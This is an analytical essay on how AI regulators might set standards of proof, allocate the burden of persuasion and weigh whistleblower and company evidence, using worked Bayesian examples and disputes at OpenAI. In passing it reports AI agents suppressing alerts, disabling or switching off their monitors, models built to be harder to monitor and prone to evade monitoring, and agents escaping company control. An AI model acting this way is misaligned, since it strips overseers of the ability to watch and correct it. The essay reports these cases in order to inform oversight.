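A standard of proof, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it, "allocates the risk of error". A little arithmetic shows how. A regulator can make two mistakes about an accused model. It can restrict a safe model, at a cost *A* that includes the company's lost sales and whatever users would have gained. Or it can leave an unsafe model alone, at a cost *B*. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model is unsafe. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *pB*. Restricting it is therefore better when

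*pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*

which rearranges to

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*)

If *A* is 1 and *B* is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the expected harm is 1.2 from leaving the model alone and 0.7 from restricting it, so the regulator should act. At 0.1, the expected harms are 0.4 and 0.9, so it should not act. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the more-likely-than-not standard.

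*B* must be a net figure, because restricting an unsafe model also deprives people of its legitimate uses. If an unsafe model would do 4 units of harm, and the restriction does 1 unit of harm whether or not the model is safe, then *B* is 3 and the threshold rises to 0.25.

Temporary measures deserve a low standard of proof because a company can recover from a mistaken order more easily than the public can recover from a mistaken refusal to issue one. A company that wrongly has to run an extra filter for a month loses some business and then switches the filter off, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital during that month. Short duration alone doesn't justify the low standard. A restriction that lasts a month prevents only a month's harm, so a shorter order reduces both *A* and *B*. A temporary measure can also be narrow. Blocking one type of request costs the company far less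 than withdrawing the model and may prevent most of the same harm.

Penalties are different because they concern past conduct. If the regulator wrongly decides against a fine, the public loses some deterrence, but the regulator can still restrict the model and can sometimes reopen the case if stronger evidence appears. A wrongful fine takes money and reputation from a company that did nothing wrong. If a wrongful fine is three times as bad as a missed one, *A* is 3, *B* is 1 and the threshold is 0.75, which is roughly the probability people associate with the "clear and convincing evidence" standard.

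American law mostly does not require such a high standard of proof, and it did not in Steadman's case. It can instead take severity into account when the agency chooses the penalty. The appeals court in his case accepted the lower standard but sent the matter back to the Commission to explain why lesser sanctions would not be enough.

Suppose the regulator in the worked case thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the released model exceeds the company's limit of 1 percent. With *A* at 1 and *B* at 4, that chance is high enough to justify a temporary measure but not a penalty for breaking the promise, which would require a probability above 50 percent even under the ordinary standard.

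The formula cannot override a statute. If a federal agency must find a violation more likely than not before issuing a final order, it may not issue one at a probability of 0.2, however high the stakes. The formula is most useful where the law leaves a choice, such as whether to open an inquiry, which model to test first, or whether to seek a temporary order.

Even under the ordinary standard, a regulator does not always have to show that harm is likely. In a 1980 case about workers' exposure to benzene, a plurality of the Supreme Court said the agency had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, but not that any particular worker would probably fall ill. Similarly, an AI regulator might be 80 percent sure that a safeguard leaves a 5 percent chance of a disaster, and that could be enough if the statutory test is whether the risk is unreasonable.

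### Whether the costs are only guesses

Nobody can measure *A* and *B* precisely, so a regulator could choose values that justify what it already wanted to do. If it counts human extinction in *B*, the threshold falls almost to zero and any accusation justifies any restriction. A company can likewise raise the threshold by counting undiscovered cures, or a lost race with China, in *A*.

The guesses often matter less than this suggests. Under the same formula, a regulator should act when the ratio of the two losses, *B*/*A*, is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

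| Probability that the model is unsafe | Leaving it alone must be at least this many times worse than a wrongful restriction |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 |
| 30 percent | 2.3 |
| 20 percent | 4 |
| 5 percent | 19 |
| 1 percent | 99 |

If an allegation is 30 percent likely to be true, two officials who put the ratio at 3 and 30 disagree enormously about the stakes but still agree on what to do. An official who wants to act on a 1 percent suspicion has to defend a ratio of 99, and the company can challenge that figure in a way it cannot challenge a general appeal to caution.

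A regulator can reduce opportunities for abuse by publishing its ratios for different kinds of harm before any dispute arises and applying them to every company. It should also refuse to multiply an enormous harm by a probability unsupported by evidence.

The formula's bigger weakness is that *p* is hard to estimate. The 30 percent in the worked case is a judgment, and few officials could reliably tell a 20 percent chance from a 30 percent one. When the estimate is close to the threshold, the formula gives little guidance, and the regulator would do better to spend a week gathering more evidence if it can do so safely.

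### Approval before sale and enforcement afterwards

Legislatures have already allocated these risks in other industries, in opposite ways.

| Regime | Who has to persuade | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective | The drug stays off the market |
| Nuclear licensing | The applicant must show reasonable assurance that the plant will protect the public | The plant does not run |
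| Consumer protection | The government must show that a practice is unfair or deceptive | The business carries on |
| Vehicle defects | The government must show that a vehicle has a safety defect | The maker does not have to recall it |

The contrast is less sharp in practice. The Federal Trade Commission has to prove deception, but it has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. An AI company that advertised a failure rate below 1 percent would need tests to support it. Vehicle law also eases the government's task. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could establish a defect from a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. A similar rule for AI would greatly help regulators, who can count how often a safeguard fails long before anyone can explain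 why.

A company can get a license without proving perfect safety. Regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough. But unanswered questions count against the applicant, and this can reverse the result of a case.

In the worked case, if the true failure rate were exactly the promised limit of 1 percent, a test like the company's would still give 5 or fewer failures in 1,000 about 7 percent of the time. A licensing body that demanded 95 percent statistical confidence would therefore find the company's evidence just short of that standard, even if no insider had come forward. The same result would not help an investigator who had to show that the rate exceeded 1 percent.

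Current AI law in the United States relies almost entirely on enforcement. SB 53's publication rules in effect require companies to produce evidence, but the Attorney General still has to prove a violation.

### David Robinson's argument for nuclear-style care

On 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in an essay in *The Atlantic* that he had quit. He had led the drafting of the company's current *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

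Robinson criticized OpenAI's trial-and-error method, which the company calls "iterative deployment". OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. In the formula, his claim means that *B* is rising. If he is right, a company should hold back a launch on weaker evidence of danger than it needed a few years ago.

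An OpenAI safety staffer who quit wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

This is advice about how to run a company and does not necessarily imply a licensing law. The headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, goes further than the essay seems to have done. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He was more explicit in a later interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. Josh Marshall's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, in Talking Points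 Memo, summarises him as saying that government regulation is necessary and should resemble the frameworks for nuclear power or aviation. If the law followed the nuclear model closely, the company would have to persuade the regulator before it went ahead.

Constantin reports that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This is close to what Robinson wanted, except that OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept the promise.

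Marshall calls the nuclear or aviation approach "eminently reasonable". He thinks the policy response is much the same whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI or the teams are just sloppy. He also notes that Robinson is not a programmer or data scientist, and wonders whether three years at OpenAI led him to absorb some of its assumptions. 凤凰网 reports that some readers online were harsher, saying that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose their shareholdings. A regulator should take these doubts seriously when Robinson describes what happened inside OpenAI, but they matter much less to his general argument, which anyone can assess without trusting him.

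A harder problem for Robinson is that engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands large AI models. They have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, and can calculate how much a second pump helps. Nobody has comparable data on how a model might get around its safeguards, and a capable agent may defeat two of them at once, as when OpenAI's agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Nuclear methods therefore seem to suit the sandbox, with its servers, network connections and human approvals, better than they suit the model's own behaviour.

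### Making the company prove safety

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the company is that it holds the evidence. It can rerun a disputed test in days, while a regulator may spend months finding out which version of the model to ask for. The burden also affects what companies choose to learn. A company that wins whenever the evidence is thin may be better off not running a difficult test, or not keeping the transcripts. If it had to persuade the regulator, missing evidence would hurt its case. Delay would also stop helping the company, because it couldn't deploy the model until the regulator decided.

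Opponents reply that companies would have to prove a negative, since no number of tests can show that a safeguard never fails. About 300 tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000. Either result applies only to attacks like those tested. The objection is strong against a law that demands proof of safety without saying what counts as proof, but much weaker against one that asks for a safety case covering a stated use and specifies the acceptable risk, the attacks to try and the confidence required.

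The burden could also favour the largest firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more customers and might help write rules that suit them. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lawmakers can spare small developers by limiting the burden to the most capable models, much as SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. But a new company trying to compete at the frontier would still face the full cost before it had much income.

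Delay is probably the most serious objection to a licensing system. The Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months, while leading AI companies release new models every few months. People would be unable to use safe models during the review, including security teams that need them to find weaknesses before attackers do. Licensing would also let one mistaken insider delay a launch, unless the regulator could dismiss weak complaints quickly.

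Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from unreleased models. A nuclear operator needs permission to build and run a plant, whether or not it has sold any electricity. The equivalent for AI would be a licence to train the most capable models or to run them inside the company, which would intrude on research much more than drug-style approval.

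After *Greenwich Collieries*, a federal agency would generally need a statute to put the burden of persuasion on companies, and one may not come soon. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation of AI, but that any bill has to survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance for narrower rules.

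Congress could shift the burden of proof on a few facts instead of the whole case. Ondecko's claim involved such a rule, which the Court left in place. The judge presumed that mining had caused a miner's black lung disease if the miner had worked in the mines for at least ten years, unless someone proved otherwise. If a regulator proves that a company left out a test result that exceeded its published limit, an AI statute could require the company to show why the result does not apply to the released model.

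In the worked case, the regulator would still have to prove that the earlier test took place and gave the result the insider reported. The company would then have to prove that it had retrained the model, or that the graders had used a different scoring rule. Without such a statute, the regulator can still demand the records. If the company withholds them, the regulator may be able to draw an adverse inference, concluding that the records would have hurt the company's case.

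## Weighing the insider's account

Most disputes over safeguards begin with one person's word. The insider in the worked case does not carry the burden of proof, but the regulator still has to decide how far to rely on the account, first when choosing which records to demand and again at the end if those records are missing. It can do this without judging the insider's character, because an honest engineer can misread a results table and the log a resentful engineer hands over can be genuine.

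### Five questions to ask

The regulator should begin by asking whether the insider saw the events or heard about them. Someone who ran the test in the worked case can describe the requests, the model version and the scoring rule, while someone who heard about the 40 failures over lunch can only repeat what was said. Most accounts are a mixture, so it helps to go through them sentence by sentence. For example, the insider may have seen the results, heard from a colleague that a manager cut them from the system card, and guessed that the manager wanted to hide them. The company could disprove the guess without casting doubt on the results.

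How much of the system the insider could see matters nearly as much. AI companies divide up their safety work, so a person who tests refusal training may never see the filters that another team adds afterwards. An insider who left before the invented company retrained its model could sincerely believe that the released model had an 8 percent failure rate. Regulators should ask what the insider would have noticed if the company were right. "Every test appeared on my team's dashboard, and I saw no later one" is useful evidence, but "Nobody told me about a later test" is much weaker if nobody would have told them.

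The regulator should then ask for a document or log made at the time, before any dispute arose. Complaints inside the company are a good place to look. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers it studied first reported the problem inside their own organisation. Such a complaint usually leaves a dated message, and the regulator can compare the insider's copy with the company's. The message shows what the insider believed that day, though not whether the belief was correct, and makes it much harder to argue that the insider invented the story after a quarrel.

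Agreement between sources helps only if the sources are independent, meaning that neither got its information about the event from the other. A server log, for example, is independent of the insider's memory. Two colleagues who worked from the same results table can independently confirm what it contained, but if the table was wrong, they will both be wrong about the results.

The regulator should ask last what the insider stands to gain or lose, because motive bears mainly on whether a person would lie, while the other questions can also reveal honest mistakes. The insider may be suing the company, working for a competitor or hoping for a reward. Beri and Baker judged that at least 10 of their 30 whistleblowers had a grudge and at least 26 had a moral motive, so some had both. All 30 had reported successfully. The regulator should therefore check an account more carefully if the insider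 has a grudge, but should not reject it for that reason.

A personal sacrifice is evidence that an insider is sincere. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. It is hard to doubt that he believed his warnings, but they could still be wrong, since people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. The company's witnesses need the same scrutiny, because many own shares whose value depends on the next launch.

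### Why demeanour is a poor guide

Officials who interview an insider should give very little weight to their own impression of whether he or she is telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports, in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truth without special equipment or training. They were right about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They correctly identified 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, partly because people tend to believe what they hear.

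Bond and DePaulo found that professionals such as police officers were no better than other people at detecting lies. They also found that speakers who badly want to be believed look more deceptive, whether or not they are lying. An insider who has lost a job over an accusation has strong reason to want to be believed, and so may look deceptive while telling the truth.

Most of the experiments used brief statements with little at stake, and an investigator who spends two days with a witness has other advantages. These come mostly from what the witness says, because the investigator can ask for details, compare them with documents and return to points that do not fit. A written interview preserves nearly all of these advantages and removes the temptation to judge the witness by nervous gestures.

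### Hearsay and anonymous tips

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that someone offers as proof that the statement is true. If the insider testifies that a colleague said the test had failed 40 times, the colleague's statement is hearsay when used as evidence of those failures. Courts exclude much hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. Agencies are freer to use it because their officials handle documents every day and an investigation could hardly start if it required evidence fit for a trial.

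In formal hearings, the federal Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies receive "any oral or documentary evidence", though they should exclude what is irrelevant or repetitive. Hearsay can sometimes decide a case. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), a man claiming disability benefits brought his own doctor to testify, while the government relied mainly on written reports from doctors who had examined him. The Supreme Court held that the reports could be substantial evidence against the claim, noting that he had not used his right to summon the doctors who wrote them. The Court had warned in 1938 that "mere uncorroborated hearsay or rumor" would not be enough, but these reports were signed by people who had examined the patient themselves.

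California is stricter in many of its own agency hearings. Hearsay can explain or supplement other evidence, but if a party objects in time, it cannot support a finding alone unless a civil court would admit it. The California Attorney General could file his suit against OpenAI on "information and belief", but at trial he will need evidence that satisfies the ordinary rules. Their hearsay exceptions cover a party's own statements and routine business records, so an executive's email is more useful to him than an employee's memory of it. EU courts have no general ban on hearsay and mainly consider its reliability.

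An anonymous tip can justify opening an inquiry, asking the company for a named document or testing one model before another. It should almost never support a finding by itself, because nobody can ask the author how he or she knows. The regulator also needs to confirm details that bear on the allegation itself. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. The description fitted and the man did have a gun, but the Supreme Court held that the police had no good grounds to search him, because the caller had shown only that he could recognise a person, not that he knew about a hidden weapon. That rule governs police searches and does not bind a regulator deciding what to investigate, but the same reasoning applies. A tip that correctly names a team and a launch date shows that the author knows the company, while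 one that gives the file name of an unpublished test result shows knowledge of the test.

### How often accusations hold up

A regulator would also like to know how often such accusations turn out to be right. The best evidence would come from an agency that investigates every accusation and records the result. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides an allegation into separate concerns and tells the person who raised them which ones it substantiated. The Federal Aviation Administration investigates safety complaints from the staff of airlines and aircraft makers. But a rate from either programme would be only a rough guide for AI, because nuclear and aviation inspectors can check an accusation against detailed technical rules, while an AI regulator may have only a company's loosely worded framework. A substantiated concern can also be trivial, such as a missing signature on a maintenance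 form.

Companies' internal hotlines provide another rough comparison. NAVEX, which runs such hotlines, has found in recent years that employers typically substantiate a little over 40 percent of reports, and a smaller share of anonymous ones. Most of these reports concern workplace conduct, and employers are judging reports about their own organizations.

The award figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission provide almost no evidence of how often a named engineer with a specific story is right, though they look far worse for insiders. Beri and Baker note that the Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and that 47 whistleblowers received awards, roughly one for every 530 tips. An award requires penalties of more than $1 million and usually comes years after the tip, so a correct accusation can easily earn nothing. Two people also sent more than 14,000 of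 the tips, which inflates the total.

Beri and Baker's own study cannot supply the rate either. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and came from 15 industries. But as they acknowledge, the lists contain people whose reports succeeded, so the sample would look much the same whether 10 percent or 90 percent of all accusations were true.

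The selection also limits what the study can show about credibility. At least 90 percent of these successful whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused, but this figure doesn't measure how often insiders are right. Judging whether being an insider makes an accusation more believable would also require knowing how many unfounded accusations came from insiders. The same is true of grudges and moral motives. Famous cases may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and Beri and Baker think this partly explains why only 13 percent of their whistleblowers sought anonymity. The study is much more useful on its intended subject, what whistleblowers go through.

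California may produce better figures. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised information every year from 2027 about the reports he receives from AI companies' safety staff. If he recorded the outcome of each factual claim separately, within a few years regulators would know how often such claims by AI safety staff prove correct.

### A log entry and a second witness

In the worked case, suppose the regulator starts with a probability of 0.30 that the invented company ran the bad test and left it out of the system card. This is lower than the hotline figure because the insider's claim is specific and every part of it has to be true. The 0.30 already accounts for the insider coming forward, so the regulator must not count the accusation again as evidence. It is also separate from the 30 percent chance, used earlier, that the released model exceeds the company's limit.

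The regulator then finds a server log entry for a 500-request misuse test in the week that the insider named. Such an entry might exist even if the accusation were false. Perhaps the test crashed halfway, or another team was trying out the software. Suppose the regulator would expect to find the entry 60 percent of the time if the insider is right, since companies delete old logs, and 6 percent of the time if not. The entry is then ten times likelier if the insider is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

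(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.06) = 0.18 / 0.222 = 0.81

The calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 30 to 7, which is a probability of 30/37, or about 0.81.

Neither the 0.30 nor the factor of ten is a measurement, so the regulator should see how the result changes with other values.

| Starting probability | If the entry is 3 times likelier | If it is 10 times likelier |
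|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

If the factor of ten is about right, an official who began with serious doubts and one who began undecided would both now think the accusation more likely right than wrong. They should therefore argue about the log entry, for instance by asking how often tests crash, rather than about their first impressions of the insider.

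Bond and DePaulo's figures can go into the same formula. Observers believed 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies, a ratio of about 1.15. An official who finds the insider convincing should therefore raise their estimate from 0.30 to about 0.33.

Suppose a second employee also says that the test gave 40 failures. If she saw the results herself, and her statement is four times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false, the probability rises from 0.81 to about 0.94. But if she knows only what the first insider told her, she would repeat the story whether or not it was true. Her statement is then equally likely either way, so the probability stays at 0.81.

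In practice she may add a little. She might remember hearing the story in March, two months before the first insider fell out with a manager, which makes it less likely that the insider invented it afterwards. If that made her statement 1.1 times as likely if the insider's version is true, the probability would rise to 0.825. But if a regulator counted every repetition as independent evidence, three colleagues who had all heard the story from the same person would appear to raise the probability from 0.81 to more than 0.99. A regulator can avoid this by asking each witness how they first learned of the test and charting who told whom.

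The probability that the company ran the test and left it out is 0.81, which is above the ordinary civil standard. But if there is an even chance that the test used the version the company later released, the probability that the company ran a bad test on that version and left it out is only about 0.4, which is below it. The log entry mostly settles what happened, but the other four questions in the dispute remain open.

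### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

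OpenAI said that it fired the three researchers after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But Forlini notes that OpenAI did not say what any of the violations were.

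On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it, they deny that they worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say that OpenAI was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Korbak has said that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. METR declined to comment to NPR.

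Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

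Wang's case is about an executive's email account that she had permission to use for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

The three also deny leaking to *The Information*, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their work. They have heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

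Each of the three knows first-hand what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them, but none can know directly why it did so. Their joint letter also doesn't provide three first-hand accounts of any one dismissal, because Wang did not take part in Korbak's exchanges with METR and Korbak did not see Wang's inbox. Several of their claims are easy to check, however. Wang's requests to the IT department should have left dated tickets, and her message to the executive would show how quickly she owned up. Balesni's managers should have his messages. People do not usually describe records so precisely if they expect investigators to find nothing, although the three may still remember their own conduct too kindly.

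OpenAI's account is harder to test because it is general. There may be good reasons for that, such as the privacy of former staff or the prospect of a lawsuit. A company also needs to control who reads its executives' email. But "clear policies" is a factual claim, and the three dispute it. A regulator would want the text of each policy as it stood on the day of the alleged violation, the investigation file, and evidence of how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things. Without those, neither side has shown why the dismissals happened.

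OpenAI staff have made similar complaints before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company told him he was getting "a firing and not a warning" because he had sent the board a memo about security. thezvi sympathises with him in *OpenAI #8*, but makes his own conclusions conditional on Aschenbrenner's statements being true. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These repeated disputes do not establish what happened in any one case, but they give an investigator good reason to ask OpenAI for its records of all such dismissals.

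### Retaliation and the truth of the safety claim

The regulator needs to test whether an insider's warning is right separately from whether the company dismissed them lawfully. A company can unlawfully dismiss someone for a warning that turns out to be wrong, or dismiss someone for a genuine breach of policy even though their warning is right.

| | Was the dismissal retaliation? | Is the safety claim true? |
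|---|---|---|
| What matters | The company's reason for acting | How well the safeguards work |
| Main evidence | Timing, earlier warnings, managers' messages, treatment of colleagues | Test logs, transcripts, settings, new tests |
| If the insider made a reasonable mistake | The law may still protect the insider | The claim fails |

Under American nuclear and aviation law, a worker who loses a job after raising a safety concern can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker. The nuclear or aviation regulator investigates the safety concern itself.

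The dispute at OpenAI shows why this is sensible. The main technical warning in the letter is that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Korbak had been studying why this had become less revealing in Astra-class models. His dismissal has no bearing on whether he was right. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that the company had itself acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. In the memo, the research leader also "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which include preserving the ability to monitor models. A regulator could therefore take up the monitoring problem at once, using OpenAI's own statements and tests, and leave the dismissals to an employment court.

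An insider's dismissal should barely change the regulator's estimate of whether the warning was true, unless dismissal is much more likely after a true warning than after a false one. Managers get angry about false accusations too, perhaps more than about true ones. The dismissal matters more for what evidence the regulator can get, because colleagues who saw the same test may now keep quiet. The three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral on this, but an investigator should plan for it by offering confidential interviews.

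Beri and Baker found that employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers they studied. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 percent received death threats. The ranges reflect cases where the record was unclear. The study covers famous cases, and retaliation may be part of what made them famous, so the rate for ordinary complaints could be lower.

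### Confidentiality agreements and legal protection

Some insiders give vague accounts because they fear a lawsuit. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced in full. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they had given little detail. Both complaints were fair. A confidentiality agreement may explain why a public letter is vague, but a regulator can offer a private interview in which the law protects the insider,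 and the agreement is not a good excuse for remaining vague there.

Kokotajlo kept his shares after press coverage led OpenAI to back down. Sayidali and colleagues stress that the law had offered him scant protection.

California has since filled part of the gap. SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and from using contracts or policies to stop them. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a dismissed employee shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, which is hard to do if it put nothing in writing.

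The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out contractors and an ordinary engineer who comes across a bad test result. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 also lists who may receive an employee's report: the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list. SB 53 therefore might not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, even if he proved that OpenAI dismissed him for them. He could still argue that reports he made inside the company contributed to his dismissal.

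The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, provided that they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. They may go straight to the authorities. If their employer later treats them badly, it must prove that it had other, justified reasons. The AI Office's reporting tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send follow-up questions without learning who sent them, which removes much of the weakness of an anonymous tip. But the Directive works through national employment laws, which may do little for an engineer employed and dismissed in San Francisco. The AI Act's research exemption could also leave an insider unsure whether an incident during internal testing is a breach.

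The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the danger involves no illegal conduct. They could report to federal authorities, Congress or their managers, and could not sign away their rights. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

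Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further than its current proposals and tailor whistleblower protection to the AI industry. They cite the January dismissal to show how hard it is to prove retaliation. The Labor Department's record supports their point. Under existing whistleblower laws, it rules for the employee in only a few percent of complaints, although many others end in settlements. A right to sue after losing a job also gives limited comfort to someone in a small industry where people know each other.

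Beri and Baker would add anonymous reporting, rewards and a dedicated office with enough staff to sort tips. They suggest that insiders could receive a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the 10 to 30 percent that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays. One objection is that rewards would attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if the office rejects them, but the office can do that only if it has enough staff. Critics of the Commission's programme say that 30 to 50 people there handle tens of thousands of tips a year.

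Rewards would do little under California's present law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent reward would be at most $300,000 for each one, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

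## Weighing the company's evidence

A company's witnesses are also insiders, with the same limits on what they saw and stronger reasons to please their employer. But a company can also offer far more records than an accuser usually can. It wrote some of these for the dispute, but could hardly have shaped others to suit it. The harder it would have been for the company to alter a record after learning of the accusation, the more a regulator should rely on it.

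### From server logs to prepared statements

The table ranks the evidence from hardest to easiest to shape after the fact.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs, including transcripts of test attempts | That a test ran, when, on which model version, and how the model answered | Gaps, deleted files, or a version nobody uses |
| Test records and internal messages from the time | What the testers planned to measure and what managers knew | The company picks which ones to hand over |
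| System card | What the company told the public | Tests left out, easy requests, an older version, stronger safeguards than those in use |
| Safety case | Why the company thinks the system is safe enough | One weak step among many sound ones |
| Statements prepared for the dispute | The company's position, and where to look for support | The writers know what they have to answer |

Software writes raw logs automatically, and copies often sit in backups or with a cloud provider. To forge a log convincingly, an employee would have to alter every copy and keep its timestamps consistent with other systems' logs. Deleting a log is much easier, so a regulator should worry more about gaps than about false entries. A monitoring log without alerts is weak evidence of safety if the model could switch off the monitor, as OpenAI has said some of its agents could.

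Test records are most valuable when they were written before the result was known. If the testers in the worked case wrote beforehand that they would run the 500 requests on the launch version with every safeguard on, the company could not easily describe the test later as an experiment on an old model. Messages are better evidence of what people knew, but staff exaggerate, joke and sometimes write with lawyers in mind. Messages can also be ambiguous, since an engineer who wrote "this is a disaster" may have meant the grading software rather than the model.

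A company publishes a system card at launch, when it most wants good news. Even the parts credited to an outside evaluator may still depend on the company. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation for the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

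Statements prepared for a dispute deserve the least trust when they help the company and much more when they hurt it. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate when it told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Answers to narrow questions are also better evidence than general assurances, because a specific falsehood is easier to catch. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading.

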